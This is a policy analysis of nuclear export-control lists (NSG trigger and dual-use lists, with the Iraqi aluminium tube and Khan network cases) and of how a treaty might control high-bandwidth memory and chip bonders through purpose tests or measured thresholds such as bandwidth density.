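The 400-hertz changer in the table does not meet the list's parameters, so in 1996 the guidelines did not require a licence for it. Governments could choose to apply the guidelines to unlisted items of significance, but did not have to. In 2004, at a meeting in Göteborg, the NSG adopted a catch-all control, under which governments should ensure that their laws require a licence for unlisted items that "are or may be intended", even if only in part, for use in connection with a nuclear explosive activity. The United States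 had already introduced such a rule in the early 1990s, and the European Union had one by the middle of the decade.

The basic principle covers both nuclear explosives and unsafeguarded nuclear plants, but the catch-all paragraph mentions only explosives. So a government that wants to stop unlisted pumps from reaching a secret enrichment plant has to argue that the plant serves a weapon, or rely on broader national law. The guidelines also let each country decide how much an exporter must know or suspect before it has to apply for a licence. In practice, the authorities often write to the company, since they are more likely to know who the buyer is.

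If one country refuses to license the twenty changers, the buyer can try a manufacturer in another. Since 1992, NSG governments have notified each other when they refuse to license a dual-use export, and none of them should approve a transfer that another has refused without first consulting the government that refused it. The aim is partly commercial, because a company is more likely to accept losing a sale if a foreign rival can't take it. The United States runs the group's information system. Since the catch-all was adopted, the guidelines have also encouraged governments to share refusals made under it, which is a weaker commitment.

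A refusal by one member does not bind the others, which can still approve the sale after consulting if they judge the risk differently. Refusal notices do not reach governments outside the group unless a member chooses to warn them. Some of those governments have said they will follow the guidelines. India and Pakistan both notified the IAEA in May 2016 that they would follow the two lists. The group does not verify such declarations.

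### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In 2001 US intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy about 60,000 tubes of a high-strength aluminium alloy, and a shipment was stopped in Jordan. The tubes were 81 mm in diameter and 900 mm long, with walls 3.3 mm thick. In its 2019 text, the dual-use list covers aluminium alloy tubes that are more than 75 mm in diameter and capable of a tensile strength, the pull a material withstands before it breaks, of at least 460 megapascals. The Iraqi tubes exceeded both thresholds, since their alloy, 7075-T6, reaches about 570 megapascals.

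The Central Intelligence Agency concluded that the aluminum tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for centrifuge rotors. Its analysts argued that a cheap rocket would not need such a strong alloy or such exact dimensions. Centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy disagreed. The tubes matched the dimensions of an 81 mm artillery rocket that Iraq had copied from an Italian design, and their walls were much thicker than a rotor's. Iraq's earlier centrifuge designs had used rotors nearly twice as wide. A US intelligence estimate of October 2002 adopted the CIA's view and recorded the dissent, and the US government cited the tubes publicly in its case for war.

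When IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, they could investigate whether the tubes were for rockets or centrifuges, which the specifications alone had not settled. They visited the rocket factory, studied its stocks and documents, and traced how Iraqi engineers had tightened the specifications over several years while trying to improve the rockets. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges and that Iraq was highly unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them in centrifuges. The Iraq Survey Group, sent by the United States to search for weapons after the invasion, also concluded in 2004 that the tubes were for rockets.

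The parameters had worked as intended by flagging a sale that deserved a closer look. Security Council resolutions barred Iraq from buying the tubes in any case. The mistake was to treat a match with the list as evidence of purpose. Many tubes that exceed the list's strength and width limits have nothing to do with centrifuges, so a match raises the probability of nuclear use only a little. Access to the end user settled the question, but exporting governments rarely have such access.

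The NSG could have tried to exclude rocket tubes by adding a maximum wall thickness to the entry, but a centrifuge builder could then have avoided the control by ordering thick tubes and machining them down. In 2019 the entry still had only two parameters. Its technical note closes a similar loophole by defining "capable of" to include strength that the alloy reaches only after heat treatment, so a buyer cannot avoid the entry by ordering soft tubes and hardening them later.

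### Buyers who stayed under the limits

Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had taken Dutch centrifuge designs to Pakistan, later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a network of businessmen. For Libya, the network had parts made in several countries. Scomi Precision Engineering, a Malaysian company, made thousands of centrifuge parts and shipped them to Dubai. Its managers said they thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry, and Malaysian police found no evidence that they knew otherwise. The aluminium was reportedly of common grades with a strength of around 300 megapascals, well under the list's limit of 460. Workshops in Turkey assembled frequency changers and motors, partly from components imported from Europe, and sent them to Dubai under false end-user papers.

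In October 2003 German and Italian authorities diverted a ship, the *BBC China*, to an Italian port and removed containers of Malaysian-made parts bound for Libya. They knew about the cargo from intelligence, and no licensing officer had stopped the parts as they crossed several borders.

The finished parts were clearly trigger-list items because they were designed for centrifuges, but Malaysia was not an NSG member and had no comprehensive law on such exports at the time. The aluminium fell below the dual-use list's strength limit, so a supplier in an NSG country could legally sell it to a Malaysian engineering firm without a licence. Lowering the limit enough to cover it would have put much of the world's ordinary aluminium tubing on the list.

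Iran's buyers used both methods, false customers and goods under the limits. The clearest public case of false customers involves pressure transducers, gauges that measure gas pressure inside a centrifuge plant. The dual-use list covers them if, among other things, the surfaces that sense the pressure resist corrosion by uranium gas. Between 2009 and 2012, a Chinese businessman, Sihai Cheng, sent more than a thousand American-made transducers to Iran. An employee of the manufacturer's own Shanghai subsidiary obtained them with US export licences in the names of other companies. An American court sentenced Cheng to nine years in prison in 2016. The dual-use list covered these transducers and officials had examined an end-user statement for them, but the statement was false, and nobody checked in time whether the gauges had reached the stated customer.

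The UN experts who monitored sanctions on Iran in the early 2010s also described attempts to buy goods just below the listed thresholds. These purchases need no licence, so there is no application to examine. The buyer loses little if the threshold is well above what the job requires. A good engineer can often use a slightly weaker tube or run a rotor more slowly, and make up the difference with more centrifuges.

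Iran's frequency changers show how hard it is to trace such equipment afterwards. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, was written to damage Iran's centrifuges by changing the speed of their motors. The security company Symantec found that it searched for frequency changers from two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian, running at 807 to 1,210 hertz. That is above the 600-hertz limit, so the Finnish model would normally have needed an export licence if its stability and power also met the parameters. Stuxnet's code does not show how the Finnish changers reached Iran or whether their manufacturer knew.

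The NSG responded to these cases mainly with the catch-all of 2004, adopted a few months after the network's exposure. Tubes below the control threshold are no longer automatically exempt, because authorities can require a licence for any tube if they are suspicious of its destination. The catch-all would have helped with the aluminium only if somebody had suspected the Malaysian firm before the sale, and the company itself claimed to have suspected nothing. The 2005 factor on the buyer's export controls addresses the other weakness, a transit country that does not check what passes through it.

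The NSG also widened its dual-use entry for frequency changers in the review that ended in 2013. The old entry covered only changers operating between 600 and 2,000 hertz, with control better than 0.1% and limited electrical distortion. Changers with 0.15% control or more distortion were not covered, although they could drive a centrifuge. The revised entry dropped the upper frequency limit and the distortion test and relaxed the control limit to 0.2%, so more industrial drives need a licence. The NSG accepted this for frequency changers, which it could still distinguish from ordinary motor drives by speed, but it did not change the strength limit for aluminium.

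## Could high-bandwidth memory be treated as a trigger-list item?

The trigger list covers a coolant pump because of what its manufacturer made it for. An AI treaty that applied the same test to HBM would need an entry such as "memory stacks especially designed or prepared for AI processors", and each exporting government would have to decide which stacks fit that description. The existing US control on HBM instead uses a technical parameter, as the dual-use list does, regardless of what the memory was made for.

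### What the stacks are for

HBM was not originally designed for AI. AMD, an American chip designer, began the work in the mid-2000s, according to AI Frontiers. SK hynix produced the first HBM chip in December 2013, and the first product to use it was a 2015 AMD graphics processor mainly for video games. Nvidia announced a data-centre processor with HBM a year later. Samsung dissolved its HBM team as late as 2019 because it thought the market was too small, Wang writes. A government that considered only the original design would conclude that HBM was especially designed for graphics cards.

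The last consumer product with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was AMD's Radeon VII graphics card, according to HotHardware's *JEDEC Finalizes HBM4 Spec With A Key Upgrade For Memory Manufacturers*, but HBM still has other uses. TechInsights' *Samsung K4C6E1K6MB 3rd Gen. 16Gb HBM2E DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* examined Samsung stacks taken from an Intel Xeon server processor. Fujitsu built HBM2 into the processor of Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. Some router chips use HBM to hold data packets waiting to be sent, and some programmable chips, whose circuits the customer configures after buying them, also include it. JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, listed generative AI, high-performance computing, high-end graphics cards and servers as uses for HBM4, I-Connect007 reported.

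In Wang's breakdown of demand by buyer, Chinese AI chips took about 1% of the world's HBM in 2024, and American companies such as Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took the rest. This doesn't quite separate AI from other uses, because AMD sells similar accelerators to AI companies and supercomputer centres. For scale, the Fugaku supercomputer has 158,976 processors with four stacks each, or about 636,000 stacks. Chinese companies alone bought some 13 million stacks from Samsung before the US controls took effect, about twenty times as many.

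The growth in HBM sales also suggests that most demand comes from AI. Wang cites a projection that the HBM market would grow from $4 billion in 2023 to as much as $33 billion by 2027. Bernstein estimates that Samsung and SK hynix together sold about $16 billion of HBM in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and only AI data centres have expanded fast enough to absorb that much. These figures are consistent with an AI share above 90%, but don't prove it.

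Graphite is a closer match for HBM than a reactor coolant pump, which has almost no customers outside the nuclear industry, because the NSG lists graphite only when the exporting government determines that it is for a reactor. Most pure graphite has other uses, so this rule controls only a few sales. Most HBM goes into AI chips, so a similar rule would control most sales and exempt the few to supercomputer and router makers.

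The stack's design is some evidence of its purpose because, like zirconium without hafnium, HBM has a feature that an ordinary buyer would not pay for. Its TSVs take up so much room that an SK hynix die of ordinary DDR4 server memory stores 85% more data per square millimetre than one of the company's HBM3 dies, according to SemiAnalysis. Buyers accept that penalty, and the added cost of stacking, only if they need very fast memory. But weather models need fast memory, as language models do. Micron advertises its HBM3E as "memory built for AI innovation", which is more direct evidence, but companies would change their advertising if a treaty relied on it.

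### Base dies made for one customer

The logic die at the bottom of a standard stack, called the base die, follows JEDEC's specification, so the stack works with any processor designed to the same specification. That is changing with HBM4 and its successor, HBM4E. Tom's Hardware reported that TSMC and GUC, a Taiwanese chip-design company, have described 3-nanometre base dies for HBM4E and for a custom version called C-HBM4E, with speeds of up to 12.8 gigabits per second on each line by 2027. In a custom stack, the customer decides what else goes into the base die. It might move the memory controller, which schedules reads and writes, into the base die to free space on its processor.

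A high-bandwidth memory stack with a custom base die comes much closer to "especially designed" than a standard stack does. The contract names the customer and the processor, and the drawings carry dates. An exporting government could ask for those papers much as it can ask for a pump's nuclear certificate. The answer would still depend on the customer, because a router company could also order a custom base die, and that stack would be especially designed for routers. The memory dies above the base die might be identical in both stacks.

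Custom stacks are also the ones a smuggler wants least. A stack with Nvidia's circuits in its base die is of little use to a company whose processor is designed for a different base die, while a standard stack fits many designs. If a treaty put only custom stacks on its trigger list, it would put the strictest conditions on the memory that is hardest to divert. Documents about a custom base die are good evidence in a particular case, but they are a poor basis for dividing items between the two lists.

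### What the US entry measures

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to its control list as entry 3A090.c in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Items a and b of the same entry cover AI processors. The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, and companies had to comply with the HBM controls from 31 December.

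The entry covers HBM with a memory bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. This density is the data rate of the stack or package divided by its area. The bureau wrote that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit. The entry also covers stacks that depart from JEDEC's standards, so a manufacturer cannot avoid it by changing the design slightly.

The bureau chose density over plain bandwidth because a chip designer could have avoided a bandwidth limit by using more, smaller stacks. A smaller stack has a smaller area as well as a lower data rate, so its density can stay the same. Density is also close to what a chip designer cares about, which is how much bandwidth fits in the limited space beside the processor. HBM has to sit directly beside the processor, and SemiAnalysis explains that only two of the processor's four edges are available because the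 other two carry connections to the outside.

Ordinary memory is far below the limit. A fast graphics memory chip has 32 data lines, each running at 32 gigabits per second, for a total of 128 gigabytes per second. Its package measures about 12 by 14 mm, so its bandwidth density is roughly 0.8 gigabytes per second per square millimeter.

An exporter needs a licence to send listed HBM to Macau, to any of the 24 countries in the group that includes China, Russia and Iran, or to a company headquartered in one of these places, wherever it operates. The bureau refuses applications by default, except when the HBM is for a factory in one of these places owned by a company from elsewhere. The rule applies to Samsung and SK hynix because both make their HBM with American equipment.

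Loose HBM stacks can still go to many other countries without a licence. In November 2026 the bureau added a licence requirement for AI chips sent to Malaysia and four other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Malaysia is a major destination for South Korean HBM, but stacks sent there probably still don't need a licence, because the bureau made the change by amending a paragraph from which the 2024 rule had excluded HBM.

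The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* sets a second threshold, because it covers only HBM with a bandwidth density "less than 3.3 GB/s/mm^2". An American or allied company must sell the stacks directly to the chip's designer and ship them straight to the packaging site, the finished chip must stay below the limits for AI processors, and the companies must account for the stacks. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes 3.3 as the level at which the country-wide controls start, but in the rule the licence requirement starts at 2. The exception can lift that requirement for stacks below 3.3. The intended effect is much the same, since officials told CSIS they meant to let HBM2 through with strict checks on the end user.

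The table gives densities for five generations. The data rates come from Rambus, a company that designs memory interfaces, and AnandTech's *Micron Unveils HBM3 Gen2 Memory* gives the same speeds per line for the first three. Micron lists the footprint of its HBM3E as 11 by 11 mm, or 121 square millimetres. The density column uses that area for every generation, and the next column shows how large a stack's footprint would have to be for its density to fall below 3.3.

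| Generation | Gigabits per second, per line | Gigabytes per second, per stack | Density at 121 mm² | Below 3.3 only if larger than | US treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 2.0 | 256 | 2.1 | 78 mm² | Exception possible |
| HBM2E | 3.6 | 461 | 3.8 | 140 mm² | Licence needed |
| HBM3 | 6.4 | 819 | 6.8 | 248 mm² | Licence needed |
| HBM3E | 9.6 | 1,229 | 10.2 | 372 mm² | Licence needed |
| HBM4 | 8.0 | 2,048 | 16.9 | 621 mm² | Licence needed |

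Real footprints differ from 121 square millimetres, but not by enough to change the last column. HBM2 stacks are smaller, so their density is higher than 2.1, but it stays below 3.3 for any stack larger than 78 square millimetres. HBM4 stacks are larger than HBM3 stacks, so 16.9 is too high, but even if an HBM4 stack were 50% larger than Micron's HBM3E, its density would still be about 11. CSIS, using calculations by Timothy Prickett Morgan of the technology site The Next Platform, also puts HBM2 below the line and all newer generations above it. Of those newer generations, only HBM2E is close to 3.3.

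### Two ways to lower the number

A stack can have more than one data rate. Micron rates its HBM3E at more than 1.2 terabytes per second, but each stack in Nvidia's H200 supplies only 800 gigabytes per second, according to the system specifications that Micron cites. The first figure gives a density of 9.9 and the second gives 6.6, so HBM3E is far above the limit at either rate.

Whether a treaty used a stack's capped speed or its theoretical maximum would matter for HBM2E. If a manufacturer sold a 121-square-millimetre HBM2E stack with its speed capped at 3.1 gigabits per second per line, its bandwidth density would be just under 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. The US entry specifies the theoretical maximum rate for AI processors, but its note on HBM does not say which rate to use. A treaty would need to specify the rate. It would also need to cover any firmware or key that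 removes the cap, as the dual-use list does for frequency changers.

The area can also change, because the US note divides by the area of the package when a stack is inside one. If a company mounted one HBM3E stack alone in a package 25 mm square, the density would be 1,229 divided by 625, or 1.97, and by that formula the memory would no longer meet the entry. US officials could still stop the sale under other rules if they knew about the buyer. A treaty could close the gap by always using the area of the stack, which an inspector can measure with an X-ray image of the package.

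### Memory that arrives inside something else

Entry 3A090.c covers HBM sold on its own. Its technical note excludes packages that combine HBM with a logic chip if the package's "dominant function" is processing. Once a company has built the memory into another product, the bureau applies whatever controls cover that product and considers them sufficient. This is reasonable for an ordinary AI chip, because the limits on processors cover it.

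Taiwanese companies reportedly used this exclusion to send Samsung memory stacks to China attached to very simple processors. Even a weak processor counts as a processor, and the exporter could argue that the memory was there to serve it. According to AI Frontiers, SemiAnalysis bases its view that the trade has ended on the companies' revenues, which returned to normal. This evidence is indirect, since other companies could have taken over the business.

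The NSG's dual-use rule on listed parts inside unlisted products would probably have covered these shipments. The processor was nearly worthless, so the memory was the principal element of the purchase, and the buyers could feasibly remove it. The US wording instead depends on what the package does, which a designer can adjust.

A treaty could treat an HBM stack as a separate item until it is bonded and sealed so that it can't be removed intact. In a finished CoWoS package, thousands of tiny solder joints hold each stack to the interposer and resin surrounds it, so removing a stack is slow and likely to damage it. Value alone would not work as the test, because HBM accounts for about half the cost of an H100, and on cost an inspector could call it the principal element of a genuine AI chip. Governments would have to agree on how to test whether a stack can be removed intact, and a laboratory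 could take apart a few samples from each model.

The trigger list's general note on components covers a listed machine that an exporter ships in pieces. The HBM equivalent would be selling memory dies with finished through-silicon vias to a packaging house that stacks them itself. A treaty that copied the note would also leave component parts undefined, so it would do better to list the unstacked dies by name.

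A licensing officer can also compare a finished package's memory bandwidth with its processing performance. Since January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) has considered some exports of AI chips to China case by case, if the chip's total memory bandwidth is less than 6,500 gigabytes per second and its total processing performance is less than 21,000. (Total processing performance is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved.) The H200 qualifies, with 4,800 gigabytes per second and a processing score of about 15,800, a ratio of 0.3 gigabytes per second for each point. A simple processor with a score of 100 and one HBM3E stack would have a ratio of about 12, which suggests that the buyer wants the memory. Fujitsu's processor for Fugaku has a ratio of nearly 5 for legitimate reasons, so officials could use a high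 ratio as a reason to look inside the package, but not as grounds for refusal.

Another US rule already comes close to a purpose test for processors, with the presence of HBM as part of the evidence. Under the foundry rule of January 2025, the bureau presumes that an advanced processor is meant for AI data centres unless the companies involved can show otherwise. According to ArentFox Schiff, one way to do so is to show that the finished package contains no HBM and has fewer than a set number of transistors (35 billion for exports in 2027). The bureau narrowed the ways to rebut the presumption in November 2026.

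Custom base dies could also blur the line between memory and processors. The US entry includes HBM attached to a logic chip that serves as its control interface. If a customer added enough arithmetic circuits to the base die, an exporter could argue that the stack was mainly a processor, even though its processing score was still too low for the limits on AI chips. A treaty could avoid this by listing every stack that meets the density limit, whatever its base die does.

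### Which list would fit

The case for putting HBM on a treaty's trigger list rests on the newer stacks having few uses outside AI chips. Three companies make nearly all of them, and the main buyers are a few dozen chip designers, so governments would need to exchange assurances with few partners. An entry that defined stacks by their purpose would have no threshold, so a manufacturer would gain nothing by capping a stack's speed or putting it in an oversized package. It would also cover a low-quality stack meant for an AI chip, such as one from CXMT's first production runs.

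A purpose test is weak because nothing about a standard stack shows what it is for. The seller knows only which company is buying, so the decision would depend on the buyer's intended use, which licensing officers already consider for dual-use items. A treaty that used the words "especially designed" would then apply trigger-list conditions on the basis of dual-use evidence. CXMT could also describe the same stack as server memory, and nobody could disprove this by examining the product.

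A parameter-based entry does not depend on what anyone says the item is for. An officer can work out the density from a data sheet, and a laboratory can check it. A router company could buy listed HBM with an ordinary licence and an end-use statement, without its government negotiating assurances. The drawback is that a buyer can stay under the limit, though doing so is a greater handicap for HBM than it was for Libya's aluminium tubes. The H100's memory supplies 3,350 gigabytes per second, and matching it would take 14 HBM2 stacks, far more than fit along two edges of a processor. A buyer could still build more, weaker chips, as a centrifuge builder can use more centrifuges, but would then need more processor dies, packages and electricity for the same work.

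Splitting HBM by generation would combine the two approaches. A treaty could put HBM3 and everything newer on the trigger list, and HBM2 and HBM2E on the dual-use list. The trigger-list entry would identify the stacks by a measured property, as the NSG identifies uranium by its isotopes, rather than by whether they were "especially designed." The strict conditions would apply whatever purpose the buyer stated.

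The American limit of 3.3 would be a bad dividing line between the two lists. An HBM2E stack of 121 square millimetres is only 15% above it, so capping the speed slightly would move the stack from one list to the other. A limit of 5 would fall between HBM2E at 3.8 and HBM3 at 6.8. An HBM2E stack would have to run about 30% faster to reach it, and an HBM3 stack about a quarter slower to drop below it, so disputes over a few per cent of speed or area would not affect which list a stack belongs on.

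The drawback of a higher limit is that HBM2E would get the lighter conditions, and Huawei's AI chips have used Samsung's HBM2E. An exporting government would still review each sale and could refuse it. Countries that worry most about such chips would want HBM2E on the trigger list, and the treaty could then set the limit at about 3 and count only the maximum rated speed. Neither version would affect the stacks that companies have already stockpiled.

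Supercomputer and router makers that need HBM3 would face the strict conditions too. The trigger list eases this problem for natural uranium by exempting the first 500 kg that a country receives from a supplier each year, and a treaty could exempt a small number of stacks in the same way. An allowance of 10,000 stacks a year would supply a research machine of 2,500 processors with four stacks each. A government that used the whole allowance for AI could build 1,250 chips with eight stacks each, like Huawei's Ascend 910C, so the allowance would have to stay low. It would also have to apply to all suppliers together, because otherwise a buyer could collect it from each of the three manufacturers.

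## Could bonders be sorted by what they can do?

It is hard to tell from a finished HBM stack who will use it, but nobody can build one without a bonder. Few companies make bonders, and each model, like a machine tool, comes with a data sheet listing its accuracy, force, temperature and speed. A treaty could therefore try to control bonders as well as the memory. This might also restrict the assembly of ordinary chips, depending on how much the specifications of bonders used for HBM overlap with those of bonders used for ordinary chips.

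### Thermocompression bonding

Each memory die in a stack has thousands of tiny solder-tipped copper pillars on its underside. The bond head, a heated block that holds the die by suction, picks it up. In some processes it then dips the die in flux, which strips oxide from the solder. Cameras compare marks on the die with marks on the one below, and the head corrects its position, rotation and tilt. It presses the die down, heats it until the solder melts, and holds it at a fixed height so that the solder doesn't spread to neighbouring bumps. The head releases the die once the joints have set. Resin fills the gaps between dies, applied either as a film before bonding or as a liquid afterwards.

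Heating and cooling each die takes time. According to the Dutch equipment maker Besi's specification *Datacon 8800 TC advanced*, the machine heats at 200°C a second and cools at 100°C a second, so raising the temperature by 150°C and lowering it again takes more than two seconds. With two heads, the machine places up to 1,000 dies an hour, or about one every seven seconds per head. An ordinary flip-chip bonder, which sets a die face down on its bumps and leaves the melting to an oven, can place 10,000 an hour.

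SK hynix's method is closer to ordinary assembly because an oven melts all the joints in the stack together. Jaesik Lee, who runs package engineering at the company's American arm, said at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026 that the hard part of a 16-die memory stack was filling the very narrow gaps while keeping the thin dies flat (Tom's Hardware, *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling*, 2026).

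### Hybrid bonding

Hybrid bonding uses no solder. A polishing machine flattens both surfaces until the insulating layer varies in height by no more than about 0.2 nanometres, and leaves the copper pads a few nanometres below it. When the surfaces touch, weak attraction between molecules holds the insulation together. An oven then heats the parts to 200–300°C, and the copper expands until the pads meet and fuse. A particle smaller than a micrometre can hold the surfaces apart over many pads.

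The benefit is a higher density of connections, which rises steeply as the pitch (the distance between neighbouring connections) shrinks. At a pitch of 40 micrometres, typical of older solder bumps, 625 connections fit in a square millimetre. At 6 micrometres, which TSMC now uses for hybrid bonding, nearly 28,000 fit.

Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026) describes two versions. In wafer-to-wafer bonding, a machine joins two whole wafers and a saw separates the dies later. The machine aligns each pair only once, so the process is fast and precise. The Belgian research institute imec and the Austrian toolmaker EV Group have shown a pitch of 0.2 micrometres. But the dies on both wafers must be the same size, and faulty dies get bonded along with good ones. Die-to-wafer bonding places tested dies one at a time, so the manufacturer can leave out faulty dies and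 combine dies of different sizes. It is slower, at up to about 2,000 dies an hour on Besi's machines, and less precise, with 1 micrometre the best pitch shown in 2026.

### Which products use which method

| Product | Joints between dies, late 2026 |
|---|---|
| HBM3E | Solder bumps |
| HBM4 with 12 memory dies | Solder bumps, in mass production |
| HBM4 with 16 memory dies | Solder bumps, in testing by customers |
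| HBM4E | Mostly solder bumps expected; Samsung plans some hybrid bonding |
| HBM5 | Hybrid bonding expected |
| Processor and HBM stacks on an interposer | Solder bumps |
| AMD processors with stacked cache, AMD's MI300 AI chip | Hybrid bonding within the processor |
| Intel's Clearwater Forest server processor | Hybrid bonding within the processor |

Memory companies had expected to need hybrid bonding sooner, because a stack without bumps is shorter. They could wait longer after JEDEC raised the maximum height of a stack from 720 to 775 micrometres. The new limit equals the thickness of a logic wafer, so a taller stack would rise above the processor beside it. Lee doesn't expect hybrid bonding to be ready for HBM4E, and manufacturers are discussing a further increase to between 825 and 900 micrometres for stacks of 20 dies, which would postpone hybrid bonding again.

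Samsung is moving earlier and has given customers hybrid-bonded HBM4 samples, but it will spend until 2027 checking whether the process suits mass production, according to *삼성전자, 온양 가동 1년 앞당겼다…HBM '적층 전쟁'* (서). *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing* (Chiang, 2026) reports that cost and the difficulty of controlling the process could delay adoption past HBM5. (Dishing is the hollow that polishing can leave in a copper pad.) A treaty signed in 2027 would therefore need an entry for thermocompression bonders to affect current HBM, and an entry for hybrid bonders to affect the generation after next.

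### What a control could measure

The table compares two Besi machines. Besi sells the first for packages with through-silicon vias, including stacked memory, and the second for ordinary flip-chip assembly. The second machine's figures come from Besi's *Datacon 8800 FC QUANTUM advanced*, the cleanliness classes from a Besi brochure, and the first machine's minimum die thickness from Semiconductor Directory's *Datacon 8800 TC advanced*.

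| Property | 8800 TC advanced, for stacked memory | 8800 FC Quantum advanced, for ordinary assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Placement accuracy (99.7% of dies) | 2 µm | 5 µm |
| Thinnest die | 50 µm | 50 µm |
| Bonding force | 3 to 250 newtons | 2 to 50 newtons |
| Bond head temperature | Up to 420°C | A separate oven melts the solder |
| Dies per hour | Up to 1,000 | Up to 10,000 |
| Cleanliness | ISO class 5, optional | ISO class 6 |

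Connection pitch is missing because it is a property of the product. A bonder's accuracy limits how fine a pitch it can produce, so a treaty could list accuracy instead.

Accuracy is a less clear threshold than the gap between 2 and 5 micrometres suggests, because other machines fall within that gap. Besi's *Datacon 8800 FC QUANTUM advX*, a newer flip-chip model, is accurate to 4 micrometres, or 3 as an option. Its *Datacon 8800 CHAMEO advanced* bonds fan-out packages, which spread a chip's connections beyond its edges and are common in phones. That machine is accurate to 3 micrometres over a small area and 5 over its whole working area, the same as the memory bonder. An entry that didn't specify which of these figures to use would let an exporter choose the convenient one.

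Force and heat separate these machines better. The memory bonder can press five times as hard as either the flip-chip or the fan-out machine, and it melts the solder itself. But limits on force and heat could miss a machine built for SK hynix's method, which only has to tack dies in place and needs neither great force nor much heat. SK hynix has bought thermocompression bonders for this step, but a company that wanted to avoid a control could design a machine with less force and heat.

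Both machines in the table have the same minimum die thickness, but a lower limit might be useful. Sixteen memory dies and a base die have to fit within 775 micrometres, which leaves less than 46 micrometres for each layer, including the gap. A machine that could not handle dies thinner than 50 micrometres could not build that stack. A limit on thickness alone would also catch the machines used for ordinary flash memory, whose makers stack very thin dies and connect them at the edges with wires. Those machines don't need to place dies to within a few micrometres, so controlling only machines that meet both a thickness and an accuracy limit would exclude them.

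Cleanliness doesn't distinguish thermocompression bonders from fan-out machines, because Besi offers the same ISO class 5 option on its fan-out machine. Cleanliness matters more for hybrid bonding, but the buyer can add a cleaner enclosure later.

Speed has the opposite problem, since the ordinary machine is ten times faster. The brochure also shows that the memory bonder's output rises from 1,000 to 4,000 dies an hour when it skips the flux dip, so a speed limit would have to specify the process. A minimum speed is still useful for excluding laboratory equipment. The University of Leeds' *Packaging and bonding* page lists a semi-automatic bonder that can do thermocompression bonding, with an accuracy of 0.5 micrometres and a force of up to 400 newtons. It is more accurate and can apply more force than Besi's memory bonder, but it is too slow for factory production.

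Even a small number of bonders could matter. A bonder running 8,000 hours a year at a quarter of Besi's maximum rate would place 2 million dies, enough for about 167,000 stacks of twelve. At that rate, about 42 machines could make the 7 million stacks that AI Frontiers forecast for China in 2026. Real factories need more because they lose time to maintenance and testing and throw away faulty stacks, but an export control that let a hundred bonders through would still fail at most of its purpose.

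### What else hybrid bonders make

In 2016, Sony began selling camera sensors with hybrid-bonded copper pads, which join a wafer holding the light-collecting layer to one holding the processing circuits. Makers of flash memory followed. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), in China, builds memory cells and their control circuits on separate wafers and bonds the two, and Kioxia of Japan does much the same. These are wafer-to-wafer processes, so manufacturers usually design wafer bonders for cameras and flash memory, and such a machine would not count as "especially designed" for AI chips.

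Someone could still use a wafer-to-wafer bonder to make AI memory. If 95% of the dies on each wafer worked, about 54% of the stacks cut from twelve bonded wafers would contain only good dies, before counting bonding faults. That yield is poor for a company that can choose its dies, but it is better than the 20% to 30% that Reuters reported for CXMT's HBM3E, and a determined government might accept it.

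Die-to-wafer machines are more closely tied to AI, but they also have an established civilian use. AMD uses hybrid bonding to add memory to processors for gaming PCs and general servers, and also to make the MI300, an AI accelerator. The same type of machine can do both. No company yet uses hybrid bonding for HBM in volume, so a manufacturer could truthfully say that a bonder sold in 2026 was designed for stacked processors, even if the buyer started making HBM5 with it in 2029.

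Hybrid bonding could also let a chip designer avoid using HBM. Chinese researchers have proposed bonding Chinese-made memory directly to processors made with older 14-nanometre technology, and claim that the result could rival much newer AI chips. Tom's Hardware notes that no foundry in China has shown it can mass-produce such chips. If one began to do so, a treaty that counted HBM stacks would not count this memory, and the bonder would become the more important item to list.

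The market for bonders is small but growing. Patel (2022), in *Advanced Packaging Part 3*, named ASM Pacific, Kulicke & Soffa and Besi as the three main makers of thermocompression bonders, and wrote that most of Intel's packaging methods used the technique. Hanmi, a South Korean company, has since become a major supplier and describes itself as the world's largest for HBM. For hybrid bonding, Besi works with Applied Materials, an American toolmaker. SK hynix reportedly ordered its first mass-production hybrid bonding system from them in March, for about 20 billion won.

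*Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that China's largest equipment makers are entering the field through acquisitions. Analysts told DIGITIMES, the Taiwanese trade publication, that US controls have left denser stacking as one of the few ways for Chinese firms to narrow the performance gap. Piotech, a Chinese company better known for deposition tools, already sells wafer bonders. If Chinese machines became good enough for HBM, controls on foreign bonders would no longer stop Chinese factories from making it, and a treaty would have to count China as a supplier of bonders as well as a buyer.

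### What the United States controls now

AI Frontiers wrote in February 2026 that the US controls of December 2024 did not target hybrid bonding equipment. The rule's text supports this. The Bureau of Industry and Security used entries 3B993 and 3B994 to cover selected tools for implanting, etching, deposition, lithography, heating, cleaning and measurement, and neither entry mentions bonders. Entry 3B992 covers inspection and testing.

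However, an older entry, item b.3 of 3B991, covers computer-controlled die bonders that are "specially designed" for hybrid integrated circuits, can move a die more than 37.5 mm in both directions, and can place it to better than 10 micrometres. A hybrid integrated circuit combines bare chips with other components in one unit, an older idea unrelated to hybrid bonding. The US regulations treat three-dimensional circuits with through-silicon vias as a separate kind, so an exporter could argue that item b.3 does not cover a bonder for HBM.

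The next part would be harder to avoid. It covers computer-controlled equipment that makes multiple bonds in one operation, though its examples are machines for older kinds of package. A thermocompression bonder makes thousands of joints each time it presses a die, so the wording covers it, and arguably covers a hybrid bonder too.

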